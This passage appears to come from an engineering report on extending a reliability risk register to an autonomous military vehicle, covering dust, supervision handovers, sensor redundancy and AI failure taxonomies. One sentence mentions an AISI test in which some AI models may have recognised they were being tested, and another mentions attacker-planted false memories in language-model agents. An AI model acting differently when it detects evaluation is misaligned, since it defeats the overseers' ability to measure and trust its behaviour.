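Using a different kind of sensor protects against only some common causes of failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar both missing a stationary object because their software struggles to separate it from the background. Engineers can often remove common causes of hardware and software faults, but can only reduce common causes of inadequate performance. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by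 the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

The benefit also depends on the type of failure. The 0.34% applies if one working channel is enough and the vehicle can detect which one is working. If every failure is a needless stop and either channel can stop the vehicle, the second channel raises the share of duty cycles with a needless stop from 3% to 5.7%.

Engineers can measure shared failures directly. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and sorted each object by whether both, one or neither found it. Repeating this count on dusty tracks would replace the assumption that failures are independent with a measurement, though people would have to label every object first.

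### The extended register

The register for the extended vehicle keeps all the customer's mechanical risks and adds the rows below. The owners listed are suggestions, based on who can do most about each risk.

| Risk | In a conventional register? | How to identify it | How to analyse it | Evidence that treats it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | New, because the driver used to make these decisions | Search for situations in which correct operation is not good enough | Failure rate in each situation, weighted by how often it occurs | Tests in each situation, repeated after redesign | Contractor |
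| Changed conditions | Present but larger | Compare the agreed duty cycle with the new theatre | Reweight the results and widen the band where tests are few | Trials in the new conditions, or limits on use | Customer |
| Retraining and data supply | Supply is present but larger; loss of old abilities is new | Review every update, and forecast the need for images and labellers | Count new errors by type, and days without a suitable model | Old and new versions compared on withheld images | Contractor, then in-service manager |
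| Deception | New as a reliability risk | List the inputs an enemy could block or fake | Performance under each trick, and what the trick costs the enemy | Trials against people who are trying to fool the vehicle | Customer, who holds the intelligence |
| Supervision | New, because the old rules discount human error | Trace every handover between software and soldier | Share of errors that soldiers catch in time | Unannounced errors on long, dull drives | Contractor, then in-service manager |
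| Links and recovery | Already present with a crew aboard, larger without one | Mark where the route has no signal or safe access | Dropouts per duty cycle and time to recover the vehicle | Trials with jamming, and timed recoveries | In-service manager |
| Unrepresentative tests | Present but larger | Compare trials with the duty cycle, condition by condition | Share of real use that the trials leave out | A separate test team, and early service records | Customer |
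| Inability to demonstrate | Present but larger | Calculate the length of each trial before signing | Compare trial length with the time between updates | A looser requirement, narrower use or a simple guard | Customer |

The Tempe crash, in which no part had broken, belongs in the first row. The portable radars whose boards failed only in vehicles belong in the second. The AISI test, in which some newer models may have recognised that they were being tested, is an extreme case of the seventh, though nothing suggests that a driving network can recognise a test.

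A conventional team could fill in most of the "present but larger" rows by extending work it already does. For the new rows, it would need people who rarely attend reliability meetings, such as intelligence staff and psychologists.

### Two entries from start to finish

Engineers would start the dust entry with the duty cycle. Half the vehicle's distance is off metalled roads, and in a convoy every vehicle except the first drives through dust from the one ahead. Engineers should also ask experienced drivers, because convoy dust could easily be an "unknown-known" event, which Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen describe in *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems* as one that is new to the risk analysts but familiar to someone else.

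They would need to separate dust in the air from dust in the equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dust that settles on a camera's image sensor and leaves fixed dark spots. This is an ordinary fault that a mechanic can find and fix, and it belongs with the customer's existing risks of dirt getting through seals. A dust cloud in front of a clean camera belongs under functional insufficiency in the original theatre, and under changed conditions once the army moves somewhere dustier.

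In the analysis, dust causes nearly nine-tenths of the driving failures. The vehicle loses 13% of its dusty duty cycles, or 2.6% of all duty cycles.

*Autoware in Construction* suggests treating the dust problem by keeping the last lidar echo instead of the strongest, and removing faint points that are not part of the ground. In its test, cones and a mannequin behind the dust were bright enough for the filter to keep them. The filter might remove a soldier in dark, wet clothing, so the safety case would have to cover it too. If these changes halved the failures in dust, the driving system would reach 98.3% in the original theatre and 95.9% in the dustier one. Demonstrating the improved figure for dust would take 24 dusty duty cycles.

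Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the vehicle had to brake. To count needless stops, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked, usually by replaying the recorded data in a simulator, and the result depends partly on the simulator. The log must therefore include the software version, the sensor data from before each stop and a note of the conditions.

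The supervision entry starts from the moments when control passes between the software and the soldier. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw a person's and a machine's decisions as two linked loops and examine each point where information passes between them. They ask whether the machine's output is accurate, biased, variable, stable and robust at the edge of the machine's design conditions, and whether it correctly represents its uncertainty. They also ask whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

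Larwood and colleagues' worked example is an invented aid for air traffic controllers, but their questions also apply well to the vehicle. For example, the vehicle alerts the soldier to take over when the software's confidence falls below a threshold. In drifting dust, that confidence may hover around the threshold, so the alert keeps switching on and off. After an hour of this unstable output, the soldier may start to ignore the alert, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, and may miss it when they do need to take over.

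One treatment is to keep the alert on until confidence has risen well above the threshold. Another is to limit how long one soldier supervises. The analysis must also show how much the 97% reliability depends on the soldier. If the driving system needs help on 10% of duty cycles and the soldier rescues 70% of those, the vehicle fails on 3% of duty cycles. If tired soldiers rescue only half, it fails on 5%, and the driving system's reliability falls to 95%.

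With these steps done, the two entries might read as follows.

| | Dust in the air | Late takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | The vehicle stops or leaves the track because its software misreads dust | The soldier does not take over in time |
| **Likelihood** | 2.6% of duty cycles in the original theatre, 7.8% in the dustier one | 3% of duty cycles if soldiers rescue 70% of those needing help, 5% if they rescue half |
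| **Treatment** | Last-echo lidar, a dust filter and wider gaps between vehicles | A steadier alert and shorter shifts |
| **Evidence** | Object counts for both sensors in dust, then full duty cycles | Unannounced handovers late in a shift, with different soldiers |
| **Success criterion** | 24 dusty duty cycles without a driving failure | Five handovers without a miss, which shows 70% with 80% confidence |
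| **Reopen the entry if** | The theatre, the convoy spacing, a sensor or the network changes | The alert, the shift pattern or the rate of driving errors changes |
| **Owner** | Contractor in agreed conditions, customer beyond them | Contractor until delivery, then in-service manager |

The likelihoods overlap because the soldier may be too late to prevent a failure that began with dust, so adding them would count some missions twice. The split ownership of the dust entry is likely to cause argument, so the contract should state the agreed share of dusty duty cycles as a number.

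### Published lists of AI failures

Several groups have published general lists of ways in which AI systems fail, and comparing the register with them is a quick way to check it for gaps. Pan and colleagues' list, which adapts failure mode analysis to AI, is the closest in purpose to the register. It gives typical causes, warning signs and controls for each of 12 failure modes. It also sorts failures into four levels: a component, the loop in which an agent decides and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network or organisation around it.

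This overlaps heavily with the register. Their "distribution drift" matches the register's row on changed conditions, and brittleness to small input changes falls partly under functional insufficiency and partly under deception. They also treat retraining as a form of repair.

Their list also shows a weakness in the table above, which has no row for miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A driving system that uses confidence to decide when to stop or request help depends on the two matching. Engineers could include miscalibration under functional insufficiency, but they should test it separately, because a network can become more accurate and still be overconfident.

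Other modes on their list, such as false memories that an attacker plants, concern language-model agents and would matter if an agent planned the convoy's route. Failures at the network level matter even without such an agent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Similarly, ten trucks with the same driving network may all stop at the same cloud. The analysis above of one vehicle's missions would then understate the risk to a convoy.

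*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) proposes another 12 modes for failures between people and agents. Two of them, a failure that nobody detects and a failed intervention or handover, closely match the supervision row. In a check of whether different people would classify the same incident the same way, the agreement scores were 0.80 and 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A register needs this consistency because a row is of little use if two engineers would file the same incident in different places.

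The published failure modes leave out much of what a defence register needs. Pan and colleagues' 12 modes do not include a shortage of labelled images or a vehicle that nobody can reach. They also omit the inability to demonstrate a requirement, because that is a failure of the project rather than the system. Nor can the lists supply likelihoods. Pan and colleagues warn that incident reports give no failure rate unless someone also records how much the systems were used. An engineer can use a taxonomy to find risks, but has to get their likelihoods from trials and service records.

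### Are these only software faults?

A sceptical engineer could say that the new rows are old problems under new names. A vehicle that stops for dust has bad software or a bad specification, and registers have been able to record both for decades. Software was already a critical risk for the contractor that built the Ministry's electronic unit, and demonstrating its reliability was controversial. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omitted guidance on predicting software reliability from measures of its development, because no available method gave results that deserved confidence.

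Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a related argument that casts doubt on the arithmetic as well as the labels. Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure their failure rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they result from the design and can be removed only by changing it. Khlaaf concludes that failure mode analysis and failure rates are unsuitable for AI, and recommends defining the operating conditions and analysing hazards across the whole system.

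Despite Khlaaf's argument, the 97% is meaningful as long as the version of the network and the mix of conditions stay the same. A network can fail every time it receives a certain image, but the images arrive unpredictably. Khlaaf is right that the figure does not help anyone find the cause of a failure. The argument is mainly about safety, where tolerable failure rates are often too low to measure, whereas this customer accepts a failed mission every few weeks of use.

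The labels matter only if they change what engineers do. One way to check is to move an entry to the "software" or "specification" heading and see whether its analysis, evidence or owner would change. The rule in Uber's software that discarded an object's history was an ordinary design error, so moving it would change none of these and a new category adds nothing.

Dust fails the check. The specification requires a 97% success rate, the driving system achieves it, and the program runs as written. The failures in the other 3% of cases can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and retraining may remove some of them while creating others. An entry that can only be marked open or fixed cannot record this. Engineers need a failure rate for each condition and a new measurement after every update.

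The car industry makes a similar distinction by keeping ISO 21448 separate from ISO 26262, its standard for faults. Salako and Muhammad describe a third standard, ISO/PAS 8800, as an extension of both to AI. The extended register builds on the customer's original list in the same way. The industry's practice is only modest support for the distinction, because standards committees can create unnecessary categories.

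Supervision and deception are even harder to describe as software faults. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the terms in current safety standards carry over assumptions from vehicles with human supervisors. When a system includes a soldier's attention, no correction to the program can guarantee that the soldier is attentive. An opponent may also use deception to exploit software that meets its specification.

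The sceptic's objection is stronger for the remaining rows. Changed conditions, unrepresentative tests and the inability to demonstrate a requirement are familiar problems that have become worse, and engineers practised version control long before they retrained networks. The objection also helps guard against the opposite mistake. An engineer who treats a loose camera cable or a badly written braking rule as an AI problem may order months of retraining when an afternoon's repair would have been enough.
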